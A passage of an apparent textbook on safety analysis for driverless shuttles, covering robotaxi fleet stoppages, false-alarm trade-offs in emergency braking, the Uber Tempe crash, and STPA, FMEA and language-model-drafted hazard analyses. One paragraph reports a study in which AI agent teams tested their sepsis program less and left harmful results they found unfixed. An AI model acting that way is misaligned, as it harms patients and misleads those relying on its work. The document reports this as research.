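Waiting for remote confirmation is a good rule for one vehicle after a collision, but it can cause problems when hundreds of vehicles need confirmation at once, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area during the afternoon and evening. From about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation far exceeded the usual number, replies slowed, and some vehicles waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Its vehicles stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times,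 sometimes because of ordinary congestion or other drivers. After more than 96% of all these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself.

Such a queue can form quickly. Suppose a city has 800 shuttles, each of which reaches a dark junction every five minutes. Twenty remote operators each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If the shuttles ask for help at one dark junction in ten, about 16 requests arrive each minute and about eight shuttles are waiting at any time. If heavy traffic makes them ask at three in ten, requests arrive faster than the operators can answer them. The queue grows until about 130 shuttles are standing still, each for more than three minutes. It levels off only because waiting shuttles send no new requests. Delays in real traffic would be worse because stationary shuttles also block the ones behind them.

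The consequences reached people who had nothing to do with the robotaxis. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. The city also warns that the risk grows with the number of vehicles.

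None of this would appear in an analysis of a single robotaxi, which is safer asking than guessing. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis that day, and argues that untangling them may be difficult if the operator treats each vehicle as independent. In STPA, the analyst could draw one remote team controlling all 800 shuttles and consider what happens if "release" comes too late for many of them. The answer depends on fleet size, so the analyst has to revisit it as the fleet grows. Waymo introduced its confirmation checks early in its deployment, and said after the power cut that it was adapting them to its current scale.

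Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark areas without power, so that vehicles there ask less often. These measures deal with dark traffic lights, but other events can also affect many vehicles at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymo vehicles, and that some ran out of power. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November, after several vehicles could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman says he wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

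A shared service can also stop a fleet directly. On 31 March 2026, about 80 to 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on main roads in Wuhan, and drivers behind ran into some of them. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with the company's cloud platform, which made each car stop where it was. The police reported no injuries and gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had not published the details by September. A draft Chinese national standard would require vehicles to handle such a loss sensibly on their own.

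Teams of AI agents can have a similar gap between each agent's duties and the overall result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal they set. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix the harmful results they found. Across five models, differences in how often agents tested the program, noticed harm and fixed it accounted for 84% of the difference in results. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably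 help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with power to change any part, and to give every agent a written safety specification. The size of the difference is hard to predict, since it was only about 3 points for Mythos Preview on a second task, and all the models came from Anthropic. *Worse Together* (2026) studies a different arrangement, in which agents serve different users whose requests compete for shared resources.

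### What STPA leaves open

Waymo was using STPA years before the power cut. In an account of its safety methods, Waymo (2020) calls STPA important for complex systems because it can identify hazards from "non-obvious component interactions". The company chooses among STPA, fault trees and FMEA according to the system and the stage of development, and has its own method for driving software. Its description of hazard analysis gives no example of a hazard that STPA found, so readers cannot judge how well STPA worked.

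Published studies are broader but also have gaps. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. The other 29 would have had no obvious place for a decision that leaves wheelchair users out of the training data. None of the papers analysed the inside of a learned component. Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, an extension that adds control loops for data preparation, training and the layers of a neural network. They compared it with ordinary STPA on an emergency braking system, mainly by how much of the system each control structure covered. A larger structure gives the analyst more places to look for hazards but also more entries to fill in, and the comparison does not show how many more real hazards the analyst would find.

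STPA itself faces two common objections. It produces no probabilities, so the shuttle's engineers cannot tell from the 448 entries whether a problem will occur every week or once in a century. It also has no natural stopping point, because an analyst can always add another context or look for the cause behind a cause.

Defenders of STPA reply that accidents of this kind come from inadequate control, and that a failure rate for each component would not predict them. They have a point, since any such rate for crew errors or software bugs might be little more than a guess. Diemert and Weber regard the adjustable level of detail as a strength, and advise including enough to reason about safety. That is sensible, but two competent analysts could follow this advice and stop at different levels of detail. Analysts who want numbers can combine STPA with other methods. The survey by Qi and colleagues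 includes combinations with fault trees, models of randomly timed events, and a technique for estimating how likely people are to make mistakes.

Once the analyst has found an interaction, its rate may be easier to estimate than either side suggests. The conflict over the cyclist needs no component to fail, so it happens whenever the situation arises, and developers can count those situations in driving logs. If the shuttle comes within 14 metres of a cyclist once every 50 hours, and a vehicle is following too closely one in five of those times, a rear-end collision is likely about once every 250 hours. That is 4 × 10⁻³ per hour, roughly 4,000 times the calculated rate at which the shuttle fails to brake for an obstacle. Most of these collisions would be far less serious than hitting a pedestrian, but the engineers should probably fix the monitor before they buy a better camera.

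## Predicting the effects of false alarms

Even if the engineers change the rule so that the monitor ignores the cyclist, the monitor will still sometimes stop the shuttle needlessly. A reflection in a shop window may look like a person, or the sensor may return one wrong distance. The sudden stop can injure passengers or people in a vehicle behind. Molloy and McDermid call this kind of failure a function "provided when not intended". They expect it to lead to a limit on how often the perception system may detect objects that are not there. To set that limit, the analyst has to estimate how many false stops will occur and what each one could cause.

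### How many stops are warranted

Suppose the monitor decides ten times a second whether to stop the shuttle, and each decision has a 10⁻⁷ probability of being a false alarm. That is 36,000 decisions an hour, or 3.6 false stops per 1,000 hours. Suppose also that a real emergency arises once every 1,000 hours, and that the monitor catches 99% of emergencies when it is in working order. (The main system's components fail much less often than that, about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, but emergencies also include people who step out faster than the planner expects.) The share of emergency stops that are warranted is then

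0.99 / (0.99 + 3.6) ≈ 22%.

Nearly four in five of the monitor's stops are false alarms, even though almost all of its decisions are correct. This is because in 1,000 hours it has 36 million chances to raise a false alarm and only one emergency to detect.

Engineers can make the monitor harder to trigger, but it will then miss more emergencies. Suppose the monitor reduces its sensor data to a danger score and stops the shuttle when the score passes a threshold. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 when the road is clear and on 7.53 in an emergency.

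| Threshold | False stops per 1,000 hours | Emergencies missed | Share of stops warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 47 | 0.23% | 2% |
| 5.2 | 3.6 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 5.7 | 0.22 | 3.4% | 82% |

Real scores may not follow a bell curve this far from its centre, so developers have to measure the trade-off. They can also improve it with better information. If three monitors made independent errors and the shuttle stopped only when two agreed, it would make far fewer false stops and miss fewer emergencies. But the errors might not be independent, because one reflection could cause the same error in all three monitors.

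The best threshold depends on the traffic. Suppose a false stop causes a rear-end collision one time in 100 on a quiet street and one time in five in dense traffic. With the threshold at 5.2, false stops would then cause one collision every 28,000 hours on the quiet street and one every 1,400 hours in dense traffic. Raising the threshold to 5.7 prevents about 140 false stops for each additional emergency missed. Those 140 stops would have caused about 28 collisions in dense traffic but only one or two on the quiet street. If a missed emergency usually means hitting a pedestrian at full speed, the higher threshold is hard to justify on the quiet street but may be justified in dense traffic.

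The analyst can also work backwards from a tolerable collision rate. If the shuttle's operator accepts that false stops will cause one rear-end collision per 100,000 hours in dense traffic, the monitor can make at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ false stops per hour. That is 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per decision, about 70 times stricter than the original figure.

These calculations treat every false alarm as a separate stop, but the reflection that triggered one will probably still be there at the next decision, a tenth of a second later. If each reflection triggers ten alarms in a row, 3.6 false alarms amount to only 0.36 stops. Measuring false stops per hour is therefore more reliable than calculating them from the error rate for single decisions. It also takes fairly little test driving, because at 3.6 false stops per 1,000 hours, a fleet would record about 36 in 10,000 hours, enough to estimate the rate to within about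 a third. The same driving would include only about ten real emergencies, and the monitor would probably catch them all, so developers would learn little about how often it misses one.

### A false alarm that prevents a collision

False alarms also complicate the fault tree. Suppose the planner fails (P) and the monitor does not detect a pedestrian (M) but reacts to a reflection at the same moment (S). The shuttle stops and the pedestrian is unhurt. An additional failure has prevented the accident, so the fault tree is no longer coherent.

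Let V mean that a van is following too closely to stop. If the analyst chooses "the shuttle is in a collision" as the unwanted event and leaves out all other failures, the formula is

U = (P ∧ M ∧ ¬S) ∨ (S ∧ V),

where ¬ means "not". The formula contains two combinations that cause a collision, but there is also a third, {P, M, V}. If the planner and monitor both miss the pedestrian while a van is close behind, there will be a collision with or without the false alarm. Without it, the shuttle hits the pedestrian, and with it, the van hits the shuttle. To find every such combination, the analysis program has to consider which components must work as well as which must fail, and this usually takes more computing time.

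Analysts can avoid this by building a separate tree for each of two unwanted events, "no braking for an obstacle" and "braking without cause", and simplifying both trees to make them coherent. In the first tree, they leave out ¬S, which ignores the chance that a false alarm happens to stop the shuttle before a collision. This barely changes the result, because the false alarm would have to occur in roughly the last two seconds before the collision. The monitor makes about 20 decisions in that time, so the probability is only about 2 × 10⁻⁶. In the second tree, they ignore the possibility that a brake failure prevents a false stop.

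The second tree also adds work. Each component may now miss a danger, react to one that is not there, do both or do neither, which gives the six components up to 4,096 combinations instead of 64. The analyst has to run every design change, such as requiring both detectors to agree, through both trees. The trees share causes, since low sun can hide a real person and also make the system detect one who is not there. Finally, to compare the two results, somebody has to judge how many rear-end collisions are as bad as hitting one pedestrian.

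Lucky stops are no longer negligible if false alarms are common. If heavy rain causes a false alarm in one decision in 100, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent decisions is 18%. In tests, the monitor would then seem to detect some pedestrians it had missed. Developers should therefore check what triggered each stop as well as whether the shuttle stopped in time.

### People who stop responding

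False alarms can also make people less likely to respond to real ones. Suppose the monitor only sounds an alarm and a safety driver does the braking. On the pessimistic assumption that the driver comes to respond only as often as past alarms have proved true, they will act on about 22% of alarms. The monitor still detects 99% of emergencies, but the shuttle now brakes for only about 21%. The false-alarm rate therefore belongs in the tree for missed emergencies too. Analysts cannot calculate from the design how quickly a driver will lose trust, so they have to observe drivers using the system.

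Owners may also avoid a system they distrust. Some of those who sued Honda over unexpected braking said they had stopped driving their cars, according to the Miami Herald (2026), although they could have turned the system off with a button. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a US rule that has not yet taken effect, would allow manufacturers to let drivers disable automatic emergency braking only in a few cases, such as in police vehicles or when towing.

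### Uber's one-second delay

Engineers sometimes deal with false alarms by delaying the system's response. Uber's developers did this in the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The developers defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration greater than 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had introduced this "action suppression" because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The safety driver was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

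| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | The software sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | It identifies a bicycle in its path. It can no longer steer around it, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | The delay ends. The car sounds an alert and begins to slow gently |
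| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed only gently at the end because of another design choice. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would avoid the collision completely. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. A rough calculation that ignores brake response time shows how much each restriction mattered.

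| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| One-second delay, as happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within both of Uber's limits | About 35 mph |
| Immediate braking at 7 m/s², with no limit on how fast it builds up | About 18 mph |
| Immediate braking at 9 m/s², roughly what police found the car could do on that road | The car stops just short |

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because the software would still have applied the brakes too gradually. An analyst who assessed only the delay could have concluded that it was fairly harmless.

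The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were also off while Uber's system was driving, and the operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had relied on operators to make up for the braking restrictions without doing enough to keep them attentive.

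The delay worked as designed, so an FMEA limited to departures from the specification would have missed it. An analyst using STPA could have found it by asking when braking would come too late. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving and changed its own software to brake as hard as allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision.

### Unexpected braking in ordinary cars

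The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has investigated several car models that brake without apparent cause. Its largest completed case covers about 695,000 Teslas from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates. Typically, a car on adaptive cruise control at motorway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of the data coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone.

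NHTSA found no collisions and closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. The company had changed its software in early 2022, and there were only three incidents in the first half of 2026. NHTSA said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. The record is reassuring for cars with drivers but is weaker evidence about driverless vehicles, because Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and nobody in the shuttle could do that.

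Honda's record is worse than Tesla's. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of unexpected emergency braking in CR-V and Accord models to a more detailed engineering analysis. CBT News reported that it covered about 3 million vehicles, 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. That is about one crash for every 61 complaints, compared with none in Tesla's 25,900 reports. Neither ratio measures the odds that unexpected braking causes a crash, because drivers are more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt. The Honda and Tesla cars may also have braked differently.

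Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. NHTSA noted that many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. Unexpected braking is hard to diagnose in a workshop if it depends on a particular road and angle of light.

In 2026, a US jury found in Honda's favour in a class action. According to Carscoops, the company admitted that its system was imperfect but argued that imperfection alone was not a legal defect. In July, Honda told dealers in a *Product Update* (2026) that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration in some of the cars in the case, and offered an update. A week later it replaced the bulletin with one describing the update as a way to "enhance driver experience". An analyst who collected failure reports by searching for words such as "unexpected" could miss the second version.

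As of early December 2026, there was no sign that NHTSA had closed the CR-V and Accord case. In January 2025, it also opened an engineering analysis of about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* records three crashes and eight injuries among the complaints NHTSA had received about these vehicles.

### What braking rules test

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, published in the eCFR, includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those road crews use to cover holes. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. In both tests, the system must not add 0.25 g or more of deceleration to what the driver's own braking would produce.

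These tests cover two well-known causes of false braking, but they cannot show that false braking is rare in general. Even 100 runs over the plate without false braking would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car brakes for fewer than about 3% of such plates. The tests also leave out some likely triggers, namely rain, fog, driving towards a low sun, bridges and overhead signs. Neither test reproduces the shadows that Tesla drivers reported.

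Carmakers argued that the standard would cause more false braking. It requires cars to avoid contact completely in its collision tests, so a car may have to brake earlier, when the danger is less certain. In the final rule of May 2024, NHTSA replied that a well-designed system would not brake falsely for this reason. It pointed out that a car can assess the shape of the road ahead and so need not brake for a vehicle parked beside a bend. One of the six 2023 models NHTSA tested avoided contact at least once in every test involving a vehicle ahead.

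Braking earlier leaves less time to collect evidence, as the carmakers say, but allowing some contact would add little time. Their main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, proposed allowing impacts with pedestrians at up to 25 km/h in the faster tests. A car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 0.9 g has to start braking about 0.94 seconds before it would otherwise reach the pedestrian to stop completely, or 0.78 seconds before to slow to 25 km/h. The extra sixth of a second would allow a system that makes ten decisions a second only one or two more checks.

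The dispute is still open. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031, saying the technology had improved less than expected. It also wants data on false braking and its risks, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes a road safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

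### Nuisance limits in aircraft

Military aircraft designers put more weight on avoiding false alarms. An automatic ground collision avoidance system takes control when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. The designers of the version that the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014 ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. A takeover counts as a nuisance activation if the pilot would have pulled up in time.

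The system has to wait until almost the last moment to avoid nuisance activations. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second, and a 5 g pull-up takes about 135 metres of height. If the system acted one second earlier, it would take over at 235 metres, a height that a pilot training at low level might pass through on purpose many times in a flight. Waiting leaves less room for errors in the terrain map or the aircraft's measured height, but it makes pilots more likely to keep the system switched on.

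## Choosing methods and analysts

Applying FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA to every part of the shuttle would take more time than most projects have. The 13,440 STPA questions from the earlier example would take one analyst 28 weeks at five minutes each. The engineers have to decide which methods are worth the time, and whether a language model can do some of the work.

### What students found in two hours

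In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared three methods using 21 students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. Each of three groups of seven used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. After training, each group had two hours to list safety requirements for the software. The table gives the averages.

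| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in the first row are statistically significant, although each average comes from only three group reports. By these averages, the STPA groups reported about 10% more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups and 45% more than the fault tree groups, although Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call STPA less efficient because it took longest. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more requirements with extra time.

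Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which usually means the share of all correct answers that were found. Nobody had a complete list of correct answers, so they divided by the total number of requirements the groups reported. The three shares add up to 100%, so either no two groups reported the same requirement or the total includes duplicates. The shares could have been the same even if every group had missed nine out of ten requirements. Counting also gives a trivial requirement as much weight as one that prevents a death.

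### Two analysts and one braking system

A study of automatic braking is closer to the shuttle's problem. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues analysed a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes by itself if the driver does not react. One of them applied STPA, and another applied FMEA without looking at the STPA results. They estimated, without precise timing, that both analyses took about equally long.

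The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods deliver similar results, and the hazards were indeed of similar types. But the FMEA contains only 11 of the 22 STPA hazards, and eight of its own entries have no match in the STPA. (The text of the study gives 13 shared hazards, apparently because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries.)

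Some of the unmatched entries are important. The STPA lists unnecessary braking twice, while the FMEA omits it. But the STPA has no match for one of the FMEA's highest-scoring entries, a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. Only one person applied each method, so we can't tell whether the differences came from the methods or the analysts.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. The FMEA contains half of the STPA hazards. If it also contains half of all hazards, the total is about 38, because the FMEA has 19 distinct hazards. The two analysts found 30 between them, so they would have missed about eight. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, from two rounds of trapping.

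This estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for everybody to find, which seems likely here. Neither analysis identifies any human errors. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but it depends on a driver who reacts to warnings and can intervene while it brakes.

### Evidence from experienced analysts

Few experiments have used professional engineers. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe one with 18 participants, seven academics and eleven industry experts. It compared ordinary fault trees with component fault trees, in which each component has its own small tree that analysts can reuse. The number of correct solutions did not differ significantly, though the participants found component fault trees clearer and easier to maintain. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

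Other researchers have compared STPA with analyses from real projects. Sulaman and colleagues cite one comparison in which STPA led to 19 safety requirements missing from the official analysis of a new air traffic procedure. In another, STPA found all the causes in the fault trees used to certify a cargo spacecraft, and others besides. They also point out that people involved in developing STPA carried out such comparisons. Somebody equally committed to fault trees might find omissions in an official STPA. In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) also prefer STPA, in their case to functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function could fail.

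There is little evidence on how closely independent teams agree. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees for the same system, but does not measure this. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, report that two safety engineers agreed on about 90% of the entries in a set of automotive hazard analyses. However, those engineers were reviewing existing entries after training on the same rules. Two teams writing their own analyses from scratch would probably agree much less.

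None of these comparisons tracked a system in service to see which predicted failures happened, so a method can do well in them by listing many plausible failures that never happen.

### Drafts by language models

Language models produce plausible entries very quickly. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on using language models in safety analysis. FMEA is the most common subject, with 29 papers, though ten of those discuss the idea without fully implementing it. Studies of several methods report the same weaknesses, including missed rare hazards and generic or duplicate entries.

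The clearest error rates are for HAZOP. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, a diagram of pipes and instruments. The resulting worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid, so a high score for similar wording is poor evidence of a good analysis. The suggested safeguards also relied heavily on procedures, which would be of limited use in a shuttle with no staff on board.

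Results for STPA are mixed. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), ChatGPT was given Leveson's handbook and asked for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. None of the hazards it listed complied with the handbook. One was a malfunction of the thermal control system, which is a component failure rather than a dangerous state of the whole satellite. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, when used alone, did not analyse the system as a whole or follow up their own earlier answers.

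Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. Siddique also cites Diemert and Weber, who used an older model to analyse a water heater and found useful information in 64% of its responses.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT with a published expert analysis of automatic emergency braking. ChatGPT was unreliable by itself, but they concluded that experts who worked with it repeatedly might do better than experts alone. The published analysis is an undemanding standard, since it lists only four ways the brake command could be unsafe.

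Most of the evidence on fault trees concerns whether language models can produce a usable draft at all. In *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase*, Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni (2024) asked chatbots for a lidar fault tree and judged an early ChatGPT diagram invalid. For *JFTA-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted trees for 123 failure scenarios, and experts reviewed them all. Experts can evidently turn such drafts into acceptable trees, but the size of the collection doesn't show how many errors they had to correct.

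Wu and colleagues ran a larger test with newer models. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on a third of a set of 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not. The models nearly always identified the people at risk but rated the risk poorly. The best score for ASIL ratings was 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones. Simple rules based on details such as speed and weather did better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

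The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. With three solved examples in the prompt, the models rated 15% of the cases that needed ASIL A, B or C as QM, the lowest rating. When Wu and colleagues also told the models to write out their reasoning, the figure rose to 41%. Models also rated some cases too high. In one, a car was already slowing down for a pedestrian 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated the case ASIL B because the driver had room to react, but the model rated it ASIL D.

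Models also left out details that affect the risk. One reference entry describes a car on a downhill road, 33 metres behind another vehicle. The model's version mentions a straight road but gives no distance. The published summary of the scenario does not mention a slope either, so the model may not have had that information.

Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to be cautious about automatic scoring. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) lists consistent, less subjective scores among the benefits of machine learning, but scores can be consistently too low.

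Scoring language models against reference answers can overstate or understate their accuracy. Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn that the models' training data may have included public case studies, which would inflate their results. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy for language models on STPA tasks, tested on real analyses by engineers and researchers. But a human analysis can be incomplete, so a valid entry from a model may count as a mistake if the human analysis lacks it.

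### Whether a draft saves time

According to Siddique, some vendors and consultants claim that AI can cut certification effort by 60% to 80%. Producing a draft costs very little, and almost all of the cost is in the review. In the HAZOP study, the cheapest model wrote a worksheet for about one US cent.

Suppose an engineer needs m minutes to write an entry and v minutes to check a drafted one, and a share p of the drafted entries are usable. If the engineer writes a replacement for each unusable entry, the average time per entry is v + (1 − p)m. Drafting saves time only if this is less than m, which means that

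v < pm.

If writing an entry takes ten minutes and 37% of the drafts are usable, as in the best HAZOP result, checking each draft must take less than 3.7 minutes to save time. The limit is 1.9 minutes if 19% are usable, and five minutes if half are, which is roughly the rate for ChatGPT-4's unsafe control actions. A careful check may well take longer than five minutes, because the engineer has to think through the same situation as someone writing the entry from scratch.

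*From Hype to ROI* (2026) uses a similar calculation for computer security teams. It notes that published savings mostly measure elapsed time rather than analysts' work. In a randomised trial it cites, analysts worked 22% to 26% faster with AI, but the evidence does not separate the effort of correcting wrong answers. Security work is only a rough guide to safety analysis, where a wrong answer may go unnoticed for years.

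The formula also leaves out the hazards that are missing from the draft. Siddique estimates that engineers who start from a draft spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking it. Suppose the shuttle has 100 hazards, an engineer working alone would find 60, and the model's draft contains 50. If checking takes 65% of the engineer's time, and the number of new hazards found is proportional to the time left, the engineer will find 21% of the 50 missing hazards instead of 60%. That adds about 10 hazards to the draft's 50, for a total of about 60, which is as many as the engineer would find alone.

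If the engineer instead spends the full time working alone and only then reads the model's list, the total rises to 80, provided the two miss hazards independently. Using the model this way makes the analysis more complete, but it also takes longer, because somebody still has to check the model's list.

Siddique's percentages are estimates, but some evidence from other fields supports both parts of the argument. He cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), a study of usability testing, human inspectors found 57% of the defects, Gemini found 43%, and their merged lists contained 84%.

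Drafting may save more time on long checklists where most answers are trivial. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found models effective at working through the STPA questions systematically. If a model could correctly dismiss 12,000 of the shuttle's 13,440 questions, the analyst would need three weeks for the rest instead of 28 for the full list. But if it wrongly dismissed dangerous entries as often as the models in the ASIL test did at their better setting, it would miss about 150 of every 1,000. An engineer who checked 300 of the dismissed entries at random and found nothing dangerous could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were dangerous, but that would still allow for nearly 120 dangerous entries among the 12,000.

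### Putting a team together

Since different methods find different hazards, the shuttle's engineers will probably gain more from using several selectively than from applying one everywhere. They could start with a coarse STPA, apply HAZOP guide words to the camera detector's output, and use FMEA for the hardware once they have chosen it. Fault trees are worth the effort for the few unwanted events whose probability they need to calculate. Sulaman and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which FMEA was better for failures inside a system, while misuse cases, which describe how a system's use can go wrong, were better for interactions with users.

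Choosing analysts deserves as much thought as choosing methods. A remote operator would probably think at once of a shuttle stranded at a junction, which an expert on ISO 26262 may never have seen. Before dividing up the work, two analysts could each spend a day on the emergency stop independently. If only half of their entries match, as in the braking study, the team should bring in a third analyst for that function. Even close agreement is weak evidence if both analysts have the same training and blind spots.

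If the team uses a language model, the engineers should first write their own list of hazards, and they should make the risk ratings themselves. They should also check the system description given to the model. In a workflow from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, the model generates candidate hazards only after this description has been reviewed, so a mistake in it is less likely to affect every later entry. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose linking each entry to the document that supports it, which would make the entries faster to check.

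The drafting tool can fail too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards such as a report being emailed with unresolved errors, or a model's instructions changing between runs. The shuttle's team should therefore record which model and instructions produced each entry, and prevent the tool from sending anything out before an engineer has approved it.

A small trial would show whether drafting is worthwhile for this team. The engineers could write 25 entries by hand, check 25 drafted entries of similar difficulty, and time both tasks, including the search for anything the drafts left out. If the drafts save little time, the project may be better off paying for a second analyst.

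## Testing the predictions by fault injection and simulation

Each entry in the shuttle's analysis is a prediction of a failure's effect. Engineers can check the prediction by fault injection, which means deliberately causing the fault in a real or simulated system. They run the same scene with and without the fault, measure the difference and compare it with the predicted effect.

### Seven tests for one fault tree

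The fault tree for "no braking for an obstacle" predicts a result for each of the 64 combinations of working and failed components. If the model is coherent, seven tests cover them all. Four inject the minimal cut sets, and three inject the largest combinations that should do no harm.

| Injected failures | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| B | No braking |
| F and M | No braking |
| P and M | No braking |
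| C, R and M | No braking |
| C, R, F and P | The monitor stops the shuttle |
| C and M | The planner brakes on the radar's report |
| R and M | The planner brakes on the camera's report |

Seven correct results would support the tree for only one scene and one failure mode per component. They would not support its probabilities, because injection shows what follows from a fusion failure, and the rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for that failure has to come from another source.

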